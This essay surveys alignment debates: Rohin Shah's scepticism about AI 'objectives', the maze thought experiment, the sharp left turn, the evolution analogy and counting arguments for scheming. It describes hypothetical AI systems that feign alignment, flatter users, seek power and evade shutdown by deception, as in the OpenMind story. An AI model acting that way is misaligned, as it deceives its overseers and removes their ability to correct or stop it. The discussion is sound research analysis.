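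He described this middle ground as early as 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that training gives a network many rules of thumb that tend to go with high reward, which it applies without working out what would earn the most reward. He thought that if researchers soon built human-level AI with methods like those of the time, the system was about 70% likely to itself be an optimiser of some kind. But he expected it to be a mixture of such rules pointing in a particular direction, which nobody could separate neatly into an objective and an intelligence serving it, just as nobody can with a human. When the interviewers asked why this would make AI safer, he said he didn't know that it would, but that it made him less confident in the original arguments for risk.

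The behavioural definition that covers all situations faces a technical problem. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action a system takes in situation $s$, and define

$$U(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The system then maximises $U$ whatever it does. In this sense, even a broken clock has an objective. Nobody can use $U$ to predict the system, because writing it down requires already knowing what the system does in every situation. If only simple functions are allowed, not every system counts as maximising one. But it is then a substantial claim that a neural network trained on many different tasks will behave in every situation as if maximising one simple function, and Shah sees no strong argument for it.

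The last definition is closest to ordinary usage. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero tends to make moves that win at Go, so people reasonably say its objective is to win, even though it does not play perfectly. But like "gets coins" in CoinRun, the description may stop being true outside the situations where people have watched the system.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives this difficulty a mathematical form. An observer has watched an AI system in some domain and wants to predict its decisions after the environment changes. The observer considers every internal model of the world that the system might have, given the data and some assumptions about how the system's model relates to the data. The system is *weakly predictable* in a situation if at least one decision is provably suboptimal under all of these models, so that the observer can rule it out.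 It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Suppose the invoice system of the previous section could also leave an invoice unpaid, and the four rules in the earlier table were still the only candidates. The system would be weakly but not strongly predictable when given a large unchecked invoice. An observer could rule out non-payment, since none of the four rules leads to it, but could not say whether the system would pay the supplier or divert the money.

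Both families of definition also have trouble distinguishing one goal from another. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of winning a tennis match, winning it by a certain margin, and winning it within a certain time. A record of victories may fit all three. Looking inside the network does not solve the problem, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for and what an internal state means. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well some formal model fits a system. That goes further than Shah, who would welcome a better definition and regards research on goal-directedness as a search for one. Nobody had found one by September 2026, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things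 a mathematical account of agents would need.

### The maze

One way to defend the strict inner definition is to appeal to simplicity. If deep learning favours simple solutions, and a circuit that searches for the best outcome is the simplest way to be competent, then training will probably produce one. Shah replies with a thought experiment in which developers take an agent that already knows a lot about the world and fine-tune it to solve simply connected mazes. In such a maze all the walls join up, so there is only one route between any two points. Training could produce several quite different agents, all of which seem simple.

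Training a system to solve mazes could produce very different agents. One might follow a wall. Another might block off dead ends until only the route remains. A third might make a map and search it for a path to the target. A fourth might have an unrelated long-term aim and solve mazes because it knows enough about the world to understand that this will get it through training.

| Agent | Training mazes | Target beside a detached block of wall | An unguarded chance to gain resources |
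|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wall | Solves them | Walks back to the start | Ignores it |
| Fills dead ends | Solves them | Left with two open routes | Ignores it |
| Maps and searches | Solves them | Finds a route | Depends on whether it plans about anything except mazes |
| Has an unrelated aim | Solves them | Finds a route, if that still helps | Probably takes it |

A detached block of wall creates a loop around itself. The wall-follower never reaches the block, because its hand stays on the outer wall, and the dead-end filler can't close off the loop, because a loop has no dead end. So a developer could tell these two agents from the others with one new maze. Telling the third agent from the fourth is harder, because both plan competently and would find the target. They may differ only when there is something to gain outside the maze, which is the case that matters for the misalignment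 argument. The same example is an objection to repairing the last definition in the earlier table by choosing the simplest function that fits the training behaviour.

Researchers have trained real networks on mazes like these. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* examines a small network that repeatedly applies the same image-processing step. The network received pictures of mazes and learned to paint the route white and everything else black. Plotting its output at each step showed that it worked by filling in dead ends, although the training labels gave only the finished route. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn from easier problems and then solve harder ones, and found that such networks can still misgeneralise their goals. These systems are far simpler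 than Shah's imaginary agent, so they support his point about competing solutions but don't show that a network would ever acquire an unrelated aim.

### Arguments that do without the word

Shah regards his table only as supporting evidence. His main argument is that any definition passing both tests would let people predict how future systems will behave in novel situations, and nobody can do that yet. The table therefore can't refute someone who has some other good argument about generalisation. He considers several such arguments and finds each plausible but not decisive.

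The most influential argument starts from what a powerful system would have to be able to do. If it can design working nanotechnology, it must be choosing actions coherently for the sake of their consequences. Nobody can say what its goal will be, but whatever it is, the system will seek resources and power and will manipulate or destroy people to get them. A stronger version holds that powerful thinking comes from a few simple patterns, such as getting things that make it possible to do more later, and that the first very powerful AI systems will use them because it is so hard to build such systems any other way. (The "sharp left turn", which the next section covers, also relies on this idea.)

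In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he came to hold a view of this kind. He used to think language models were safe simulators of text, and that a little fine-tuning would not change them much. He now thinks he failed to take seriously that a system with useful superhuman ability must have some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, and must in that sense be goal-directed.

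Shah says only that he does not have high confidence in the argument, and he doesn't go through the debate about it. Applying his two tests shows where the difficulty lies. Gillen's requirement is very probably true of any system that can do original engineering, but a system could meet it while using its model of consequences only for the task it has been given. The argument gives reason to predict a bid for power only if the system also applies that model to its own situation, cares about outcomes well beyond the task, and has nothing else in its make-up that rules the bid out. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading attempts to prove this step mathematically face five separate challenges.

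The argument from general-purpose search is that a search procedure that can find plans for any goal would be extremely useful, so advanced AI will probably contain one, and the familiar reasoning about instrumental goals will then apply. Shah agrees that AI systems could work like this, but he thinks it is one of many possible designs and isn't confident that training will produce it.

Others argue that strong enough training will produce misaligned systems with reason to seek power. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, selects for whatever scores best. Getting a high score will sometimes conflict with doing what people want, so a system that cares directly about its score should eventually outscore one that cares about doing what people want. Training should therefore produce the first kind. Shah finds this fairly convincing for training that is as strong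 as it could possibly be. But the first superhuman systems will be nowhere near the best possible score. A chess player can beat every living opponent and still play far from perfectly, and it's an open question whether AI systems need to care directly about their score to beat people at most things.

A common argument for optimism is that powerful systems need clear concepts that work across many tasks, so those concepts should carry over to novel situations, including the concepts people use to describe good behaviour. Shah agrees that clear concepts should carry over. He expects GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to keep to good spelling and grammar in most unfamiliar situations because it has clear concepts of both. But having a concept doesn't determine how a system will use it. A system that understands manipulation well could protect its users from propaganda, or it could talk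 them into giving it more freedom to pursue its own ends. Its helpfulness in training doesn't show which it will do, because a system that was waiting for its chance would also have been helpful. Shah points out that the essay he cites for this argument gives the approach it suggests only a 10% chance of working in the short term and 5% in the long term.

Another hopeful argument is that developers train AI systems on short tasks, so the systems will care only about short-term results and will have no use for power. Shah replied in 2023 that developers choose short tasks because of their long-term effects. A chief executive's daily work is supposed to make the company succeed over many years, and a system trained on that work might come to care about the long-term success itself. This would be the kind of goal misgeneralisation that Shah and colleagues describe.

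### What Shah is willing to predict

Shah thinks that generalisation is sometimes predictable. He is confident that GPT-3, given an English sentence it has never seen, will continue it in English, apart from trivial exceptions such as a sentence that asks for a French translation. He would not be confident of the equivalent result for a sentence in a newly discovered ancient language. He also thinks that simplicity bias is enough to predict that an AI system won't set money on fire or believe that 2 + 2 = 5. But he doesn't think it is enough to show whether the pessimists or the optimists are right, unless someone uses it to strengthen one of the more specific arguments.

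AIXI is at the other extreme. It is an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computation, so nobody could run it, but Shah is fairly confident that if someone did, it would pursue instrumental goals in ways its makers did not want. Its search for the best actions might find ones that seize control of whatever produces the reward, or other agents might gain control by manipulating its predictions. AIXI satisfies the strict inner definition by construction, whereas with deep learning we have to guess whether training has produced the right sort of circuit.

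Shah therefore suggests dropping the word "objective" in most arguments and instead stating what the system did in training, what it will do in a given situation, and why. In CoinRun, the agent reached the coin in training, and the prediction is that it will run past the coin in a level where the coin is somewhere else. The reason might be that heading right is an easier rule to learn than recognising a coin. Stating the reason lets anyone dispute or test it, whereas saying that the agent's objective is to go right makes the same guess look like an observation.

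Shah concludes that arguments about unintended objectives are strong enough to justify work on alignment, a step from plausibility to action that a later section examines. He doesn't think they show that humanity is doomed without that work, and he considers confident optimism no better supported than confident pessimism. He also doesn't claim to address every argument for doom. One reader of the essay thought a very high probability of doom was justifiable if developers lose the ability to learn by trial and error. Shah replied that this was a separate argument, outside his scope because it didn't depend on how systems generalise. He says he would not be shocked if people could one day predict generalisation with confidence.

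### Predicting people by their goals

The most serious objection in the essay's comments is that people routinely and successfully predict one another's behaviour from their goals. Human brains are large neural networks that learn many tasks in many environments, and the most capable AI systems will be too. If Shah's reasoning shows that nobody should talk about the goals of AI systems, it seems to show the same about the goals of people, which is absurd.

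Shah accepts part of the parallel. He agrees that taking human objectives too literally leads to bad predictions, but his examples show that these can understate conflict as well as overstate it. One could argue that each person will try to exterminate all the others, because everyone has an objective and power helps with any objective. One could also argue that people never come into conflict, because they grow up in similar environments and so must share the same objectives. He agrees that people often take chances to gain power, and that they might behave worse if some were far more capable than others. But they also pass up many such chances, so he thinks it would be a mistake to be confident that people are very power-seeking.

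He says that predictions from human goals succeed because the listener fills in what the stated goal leaves out. When someone says that Alice is trying to advance her career, nobody concludes that she will sacrifice everything else to it. Bob can try to win a game of chess without wanting to turn the universe into a computer that guarantees victory. People also have long experience of other people and can consult their own minds to guess what an angry or ambitious person would do, but neither source of evidence is available for future AI.

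The objector accepted the same unspoken qualifications for the goals of AI systems and thought the argument for risk would survive them. He then asked about creatures nobody has experience of, such as aliens who landed yesterday or octopuses bred for intelligence for a century, and suggested that it would make sense to think about what they wanted. Shah said he would still talk directly about how they might behave in new situations, though he added that people could study the octopuses for years, as they probably will with AI. If he knew only that the creatures had done X so far, he might well predict more of X, which looks much like saying that X is their goal, but he would be far less sure of it.

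The objector's other thought experiment begins with a randomly chosen modern American whose mind someone has uploaded to a computer. The upload runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, in a billion copies that do work throughout the economy, while an automatic process like gradient descent makes them more competent every week. After a few years they effectively run the world and could take it over. In the later cases, the upload is a person from some time in the past 10,000 years, then an intelligent octopus from another Earth, and then an artificial neural network. The objector gave his gut estimates for each:

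| Who runs the world | Chance of seizing power | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A modern American | 90% | 15% |
| A human from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% |
| An intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% |
| An artificial neural network | 98% | 95% |

He based these on the history of conquest, genocide and purges, and on how people treat animals. Another reader reversed the octopus case, imagining a human upload running a planet of octopuses. The upload could spare them while giving up almost nothing, so the reader asked why anyone would predict that they would die out. The objector replied that many humans might not be that generous, and that he had no reason to think octopuses would value generosity at all.

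Shah agreed that an enslaved human would probably take over the world if given the chance. But he thought training might make the upload enjoy its work, in which case it probably would not take over. The objector agreed that this was a reason for hope. Shah did not change his mind about AI, because even if the uploads caused a disaster, the reasons would differ from those in the usual story of misalignment.

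The estimates give some support to Shah's caution. The chance of catastrophe climbs from 15% to 95% as the creature becomes less human and experience of people becomes less relevant. The high figure for the neural network assumes that its values would be very different from ours, which is the disputed prediction about generalisation. Still, Shah has not shown that goals are useless for predicting unfamiliar minds. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* points out that saying a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination helps people predict what it will do, and argues that the case for risk needs only this kind of goal-like behaviour. For example, people can predict that the car will look for another route when a road is closed. *Math for AI safety* notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Shah's objection applies when people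 go from describing cases like these to predicting what a system would do with a chance to disempower humanity.

### Shah's later statements

Shah still holds the central claim. In December 2025, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the arguments he had seen make catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to deserve a lot of effort, but that none of them shows it to be the default outcome. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He also said that Yudkowsky's case persuades him that misaligned goals are plausible, but not that they are extremely likely.

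He also gave little weight to the good behaviour of current systems. He had become worried about systems whose reasoning people would struggle to follow or oversee, and current systems are mostly not like that. He was just as reluctant to treat recent examples of scheming as a sign of disaster to come. Some looked to him like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction, and others like a model protecting values that its developers might well have wanted it to have.

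His attitude to short horizons has changed. He told Wiblin that developers would train systems by reinforcement learning on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, but not a year. Even if such training accidentally taught a system to deceive, he said, the default prediction should be that it will try to get a high score by the end of the week, which doesn't require taking over the world. He added that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and that he knew of no argument ruling this out.

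The two positions are compatible if a default is only a best guess. In 2023 Shah denied that short tasks could justify confidence that a system wouldn't seek power, and he still does. But "it will care about the week's score" is itself a prediction about generalisation, so his own objection about the chief executive could be raised against it. Someone who found that objection convincing in 2023 could reasonably ask why the short-term goal is now the more likely result. Shah has other reasons for optimism. He expects many of the underlying problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them, although he accepts that their methods will have to generalise from systems too weak to take over to systems strong enough to do so. In 2019 he estimated a chance of about 90% that, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, AI would not cause human extinction by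 working against people. He called that figure extremely rough, and his main reason for it was that gradual progress would let developers correct their systems as they went.

His planning reflects the same uncertainty. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* quotes him as saying that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and does not try to forecast every problem that AI will ever cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Shah wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes training methods and better oversight to produce an aligned model, as well as monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

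## The view that capabilities will carry over and alignment will not

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, expect an AI system's abilities to carry over to situations far outside its training, and the good behaviour its developers trained into it to fail there. Shah thinks nobody can yet support this kind of prediction. Both Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible. Soares compares it to mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times, and Yudkowsky thinks researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. But they are pessimistic about the methods people have now, and about having only one chance to get it right.

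### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems begin to work really well in domains far from their training, including some that would let them reshape the world. He guesses that some team will train a system that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that this system will threaten everyone more or less by itself. Its developers need not have trained it for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares has in mind a system with the general kind of intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, not one that repeatedly redesigns itself, though he thinks that could happen too.

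He illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems readily pursue objectives described in English. The company trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting their side effects. They also learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. The training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad outcomes are unlikely carries over well, because accurate beliefs help with everything, but the training that made it accept shutdown does not. The system starts trying to avoid shutdown, by deception if that is useful.

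Soares takes a puzzle from Yudkowsky that shows how much they think developers need to achieve. An AI system has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cell, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great capability. Producing strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards shows that they can restrain it. In the OpenMind story, the company has good evidence that it can direct and restrain its systems, but all of it comes from systems that could not have copied a strawberry.

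### Why beliefs would improve and aims would not

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by feedback. When a false belief leads to failed predictions, a learner can use the failures to correct it. Questions about how the world works also have roughly one right answer, so systems that learn in different ways should end up with similar beliefs. But a system can pursue any of a huge number of aims with equal competence. Soares describes capability as an "attractor well", a low point that many different paths of training slide into.

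The argument has five steps:

1. Good reasoning helps with almost every task, so almost any training strengthens it, and it carries over to new domains. *(Generalisation of capability)*
2. A mistaken belief makes plans fail, so a capable system will tend to find and correct it, even after training ends. *(Capability)*
3. Training leaves the system with aims that fit the training signal but differ from the intended ones. *(What training produces)*
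4. The system keeps those aims as it becomes more capable, because it judges any possible change by the aims it already has. *(Generalisation behaviour)*
5. Once it could get its way, those aims prevail over the restraints that developers trained into it. *(Generalisation behaviour)*

Few people dispute that good reasoning is useful almost everywhere. The last three steps are predictions about what training produces and how that carries over, and each needs its own evidence.

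The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the third step with an AI system trained to paint a barn red. The system might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely develop many such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but nobody can say what the system would pursue if it became much more intelligent. According to another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, it would pursue something that looks pointless to people and cause human extinction as a side effect, even if its developers weren't malicious and it didn't resent its instructions.

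In a more recent version of the argument, the main problem is explicitly not overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Suppose developers mean to train a model on weather records and accidentally give it the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be bad at reciting the weather, but it may well know more and reason better than before. On this view, a model can learn something about thinking from almost any data about the world, so developers can make many mistakes and still get a capable system. But it can learn to value what people value only from their feedback, and it will learn any mistakes in that feedback too.

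Capable systems can also repair their own abilities. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that problems with logarithms almost always have answers beginning with 2. When it applies the rule to calculations for a suspension bridge, its figures will be inconsistent, and a capable model will eventually trace the error. Now suppose that the people rating another model's answers slightly preferred flattery, and that this model learned to want users to depend on it. It may notice the desire, but it won't get similar evidence that the desire is a mistake, and whether it tries to get rid of it depends on what else it wants. Developers could try to train the model to want whatever values they intended, but they would face the same problem of instilling that desire accurately.

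This version includes the further claim that the intended aims may not even score best in training. A model with something like human empathy might pause at some point in ten million calculus problems to wonder whether it could be doing something better for people, and so score slightly lower than a model that cared only about the problems. Training would then be rewarding the wrong thing, which would cause trouble even if everything the system learned carried over perfectly. The amount of trouble depends on how close training gets to the best possible score, and Shah's point that systems can far outperform people without getting near that score applies here too.

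Critics of the asymmetry point out that training on human preferences also provides feedback. A network gets a worse score for a harmful answer just as it does for a wrong sum, and developers put great effort into examples of safe behaviour. Yudkowsky answers that the score reflects only what the raters believe, so a system can raise it by deceiving them, but no deception will make a bridge stand up. The difference is real, but its size depends on how often raters are wrong and whether the system learns to exploit their errors or simply learns what they usually reward.

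Another objection is that alignment may need much less information than capability. A model trained on most of what people have written already contains a lot of information about human values, so developers may only have to train it to use that information. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, but fine-tuning it to write summaries cost only thousands. This shows that redirecting a capable model can be cheap when people can judge the results, but it is weaker evidence about tasks whose results they can't judge.

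Developers also get a kind of feedback on alignment when they learn from failures and change their methods. Defenders of the asymmetry reply that this feedback is only as good as people's ability to notice that something has gone wrong, and people often can't tell even in hindsight. Critics answer that human judgement is unreliable mostly in borderline cases, and that people reliably say they don't want to be killed, provided they understand that a plan would kill them. The dispute therefore depends on whether overseers, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could understand the plans of a system more capable than they are.

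### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares offer human evolution as their main empirical evidence. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping its relatives. But people did not come to care about inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment that was enough to spread their genes. They knew nothing about genes, so they couldn't have chosen these things by reasoning about them. People today could reason that way, yet they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Human abilities carried over from the savannah to new settings, including the Moon, but the link between human desires and reproduction weakened.

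In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tests the claim by imagining that someone offers to kill you now and replace you with a being made from your atoms, which would spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can. If you cared above all about genetic fitness, this would be one of the best offers you ever had.

The analogy also illustrates the claim that systems correct their abilities but not their aims. A rush of adrenaline helped people escape from tigers but hinders them in a maths exam, so people who want to pass learn to keep calm. They do not try to bring their sexual desires back into line with reproduction, because doing so would not get them anything they want. Yudkowsky adds that contraception arrived late in human history, in a burst of other technology, and that many of the conditions that had kept desire and reproduction together disappeared at about the same time.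 He expects a rapid gain in AI capabilities to break many safeguards at once in the same way.

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that both the sudden rise in human abilities and the mismatch with fitness had causes that are absent from AI development. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Human culture allows knowledge to pass on too. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human abilities rose suddenly because culture removed a limit on passing on knowledge, and intelligence has no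 general tendency to take off suddenly.

AI developers don't face that bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas a process like evolution would create millions of learners, let each learn for a lifetime and then delete it. Pope argues that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more optimisation than the outer process meant to control it, and then leave the inner process unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which gives other manufacturers nothing to learn about their own cars.

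He also rejects the comparison that treats ancestral humans as a system in training and modern humans as the same system in use. Each brain learns from its own experiences and rewards, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs of the same design on different data than like one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Comparing them gives little evidence about what a single trained system does when its surroundings change.

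This is a good objection to treating evolution as a large-scale CoinRun, but it does less damage to the broader point that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that cares about other things. People who grow up with contraception and biology lessons still don't adopt genetic fitness as their aim. Pope would attribute this to evolution working on two levels. It could shape the brain's reward system but not direct what happened within each lifetime, while developers can train a system's behaviour directly. So the analogy is informative about AI only to the extent that AI training shares that structure, and people disagree about how much it does. The question has become harder since 2023 because some readers think that models which reason at length before answering reintroduce something like evolution's two levels.

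In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope sets too high a standard for analogies. Even if people could fully explain one development in human history, he says, it wouldn't follow that nobody should cite evolution as evidence for anything, and the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope answers that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes, in which case one is no evidence about the other.

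Other critics deny that evolution failed at all. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that it is technically wrong to say evolution optimised people for fitness, and that human evolution may even be weak evidence that alignment carries over robustly. One version of this argument is that selection shaped desires for food, status, sex and children, and most people still have them. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence has greatly increased the number of human genes in the world. It adds that if intelligent species usually drifted away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had died out. However, birth rates in several rich countries have fallen far below replacement, and in South Korea below one child per woman. Whether evolution counts as a success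 therefore depends on the measure used and the period considered.

The analogy shows that a process can produce general intelligence without producing a mind that pursues what the process selected for. But a single case can't show how often this happens, especially when people design and supervise the training process.

Pope thinks very fast progress could come from AI systems doing AI research, or from systems that gather their own training data. He expects people to be able to study both experimentally as they develop, and alignment methods to keep working. As evidence, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and says he doesn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. Most of these advances make training cheaper or more efficient. They don't test what happens when a system gains options that no earlier system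 had, which is what worries Soares.

### Counting the aims that fit

The barn example suggests an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Many aims fit the training data, but the developers intended only a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others. This is called a counting argument. Carlsmith examined one in a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other aims later. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific aim to score well. A schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because scoring well protects its chance to pursue that aim. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers.

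Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. There are far more ways to fit the training data and fail on new examples than to fit the data and succeed, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. With 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums, there are about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ ways to assign a sum to every pair. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these fit all 992 training problems. The fraction of those that would get even half the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute, yet networks do learn to add.

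Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on other data. These networks were nearly perfect in training and close to chance on new examples. Ordinary training repeatedly missed these bad solutions, even though they surrounded the solution it found, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If one draws a straight line at random between two points on a circle, the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on what "at random" means. Choosing the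 two end points evenly around the circle gives 1/3. Choosing a point evenly along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the line's midpoint evenly within the circle gives 1/4. It is at least as unclear what choosing an aim at random would mean.

The same post gives the example of intelligent animals, which often have legs because evolution favoured them. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, and most would yield shapeless lumps of brain tissue. The post grants that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence weakens as the counting departs from how developers actually train AI systems. In the comments, a reader objects that friendly aims would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The reply is that this objection is itself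 a counting argument, because it counts across possible spaces.

Still, people do sensibly spread their belief over possibilities. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Before hearing any evidence, most of us would put the chance that a particular resident is the murderer at about one in a thousand. Carlsmith also prefers a looser counting argument, that because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves real weight until someone gives a reason to dismiss it. Belrose and Pope think this argument fails too, because there also seem to be many ways to end up with an overfitted network.

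### Counting programs instead of outputs

Evan Hubinger, another participant in the discussion, accepts that counting outputs is a mistake and counts programs instead. If a computer's memory is filled with random bits, a program whose essential part takes $k$ bits will turn up with probability $2^{-k}$, whatever the remaining bits are. A rule like "draw a straight line through the points" has a much shorter essential part than a memorised list of points. Counted this way, more programs generalise than memorise, so the parody no longer works.

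Hubinger argues that scheming could still come out ahead. Suppose that specifying an aligned aim takes 15 bits. Specifying that the system has some long-term aim takes 10 bits, and specifying exactly which one takes another 20. (The figures are only for illustration.)

| What the program must specify | Bits | Share of random programs |
|---|---|---|
| The aligned aim | 15 | 1 in 32,768 |
| One particular long-term aim | 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion |
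| Some long-term aim, no matter which | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |

The aligned aim is far more likely than any particular rival. But a schemer can have any long-term aim, and all of those aims together are 32 times as likely as the aligned one. If "some long-term aim" took 20 bits instead of 10, the aligned aim would be 32 times as likely as all of them together. The conclusion comes entirely from the assumed lengths, which Hubinger acknowledges one could contest. The calculation also assumes that a network stores its aim in a separate place. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and think that talk of an AI system's goals is usually just a summary of patterns in its behaviour.

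They also object that gradient descent doesn't pick programs at random. Hubinger agrees that it would be better to count over the settings of real neural networks, but says nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. The counting argument is therefore valid in form but lacks the numbers it needs.

Steven Byrnes adds that counting and simplicity are the same consideration, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free to vary. He also explains why the success of ordinary machine learning doesn't settle the question. If a system understands that it is in training and can plan ahead, almost any aim gives it reason to produce the right answers, so the training data can't rule that aim out. The CoinRun agent couldn't reason this way. Another reader notes that moving the coin in a few levels largely corrected that agent's behaviour, although countless strange rules would also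 have fitted those levels. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this sort of scheming. The counting argument therefore can't show that training will produce systems able to scheme, and is evidence only about the aims such systems would have.

### The prior each side needs

A prior is the probability that someone gives to each possibility before seeing the data. Suppose that $N$ unintended aims fit the training data exactly as well as the intended one, and that each has a prior probability $w$ times that of the intended aim. Training can't change these ratios, because all the aims predict the same behaviour in training. If these are the only candidates, the chance that the system has the intended aim is

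$$P(\text{intended}) = \frac{1}{1 + Nw}.$$

Even with the number of unintended aims fixed at 1,000, the chance of getting the intended aim varies widely with how likely each unintended aim is relative to it. With equal priors ($w = 1$), the chance is about 0.1%. If each unintended aim is a thousandth as likely as the intended one, it is 50%. If each is a hundred-thousandth as likely, it is 99%.

Confident pessimists need a prior that gives unintended aims a high combined probability, not just a long list of such aims. Confident optimists need the way networks learn to favour the intended aim, or others that people would be happy with, so strongly that the rivals have very little combined probability. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but showing that the usual counting argument is unsound can't support so low a figure. They rely partly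 on evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. But the evidence for this simplicity bias comes mostly from ordinary tasks, and such a change may not be hard to learn for a system that already distinguishes tests from real use.

The asymmetry argument depends less on the prior in the version where the intended aim lowers a model's score during training. If empathy slightly lowers the score, for example, the training data themselves favour other aims. Researchers could in principle measure that reduction, which makes this version easier to test than the argument from the number of possible aims.

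### Whether trained restraints would survive

The prediction of disaster depends on a system's unintended aims overriding any restraints it has learned. Yudkowsky compares training a capable system to accept shutdown with teaching it that, as a special exception, 222 + 222 = 555. A system that has worked out arithmetic from many examples might give that answer in training, but the exception would probably fail on unfamiliar problems. He argues that accepting shutdown similarly conflicts with general reasoning, because a system can't achieve its aims after someone has switched it off. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down without itself trying to cause the shutdown.

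The comparison assumes that accepting shutdown is a kind of mistake, which is true for a system that wants only to bring about some outcome. But a system that also cares about staying under human control makes no error in reasoning when it stops on request, just as an honest person makes no error in passing up a profitable lie. MIRI's failure shows that it is hard to write down an ideal agent with this property. It doesn't show whether trained networks have a lasting version of the property that nobody wrote down, which is a separate question about generalisation.

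Soares admits his view is awkward to test. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expected AI systems to get better at those. He says chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but a more intelligent chimpanzee is no more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. He thinks a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might also change it, though he can't say in advance which levels. He calls it inconvenient that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the 2025 book, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for offering an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute.

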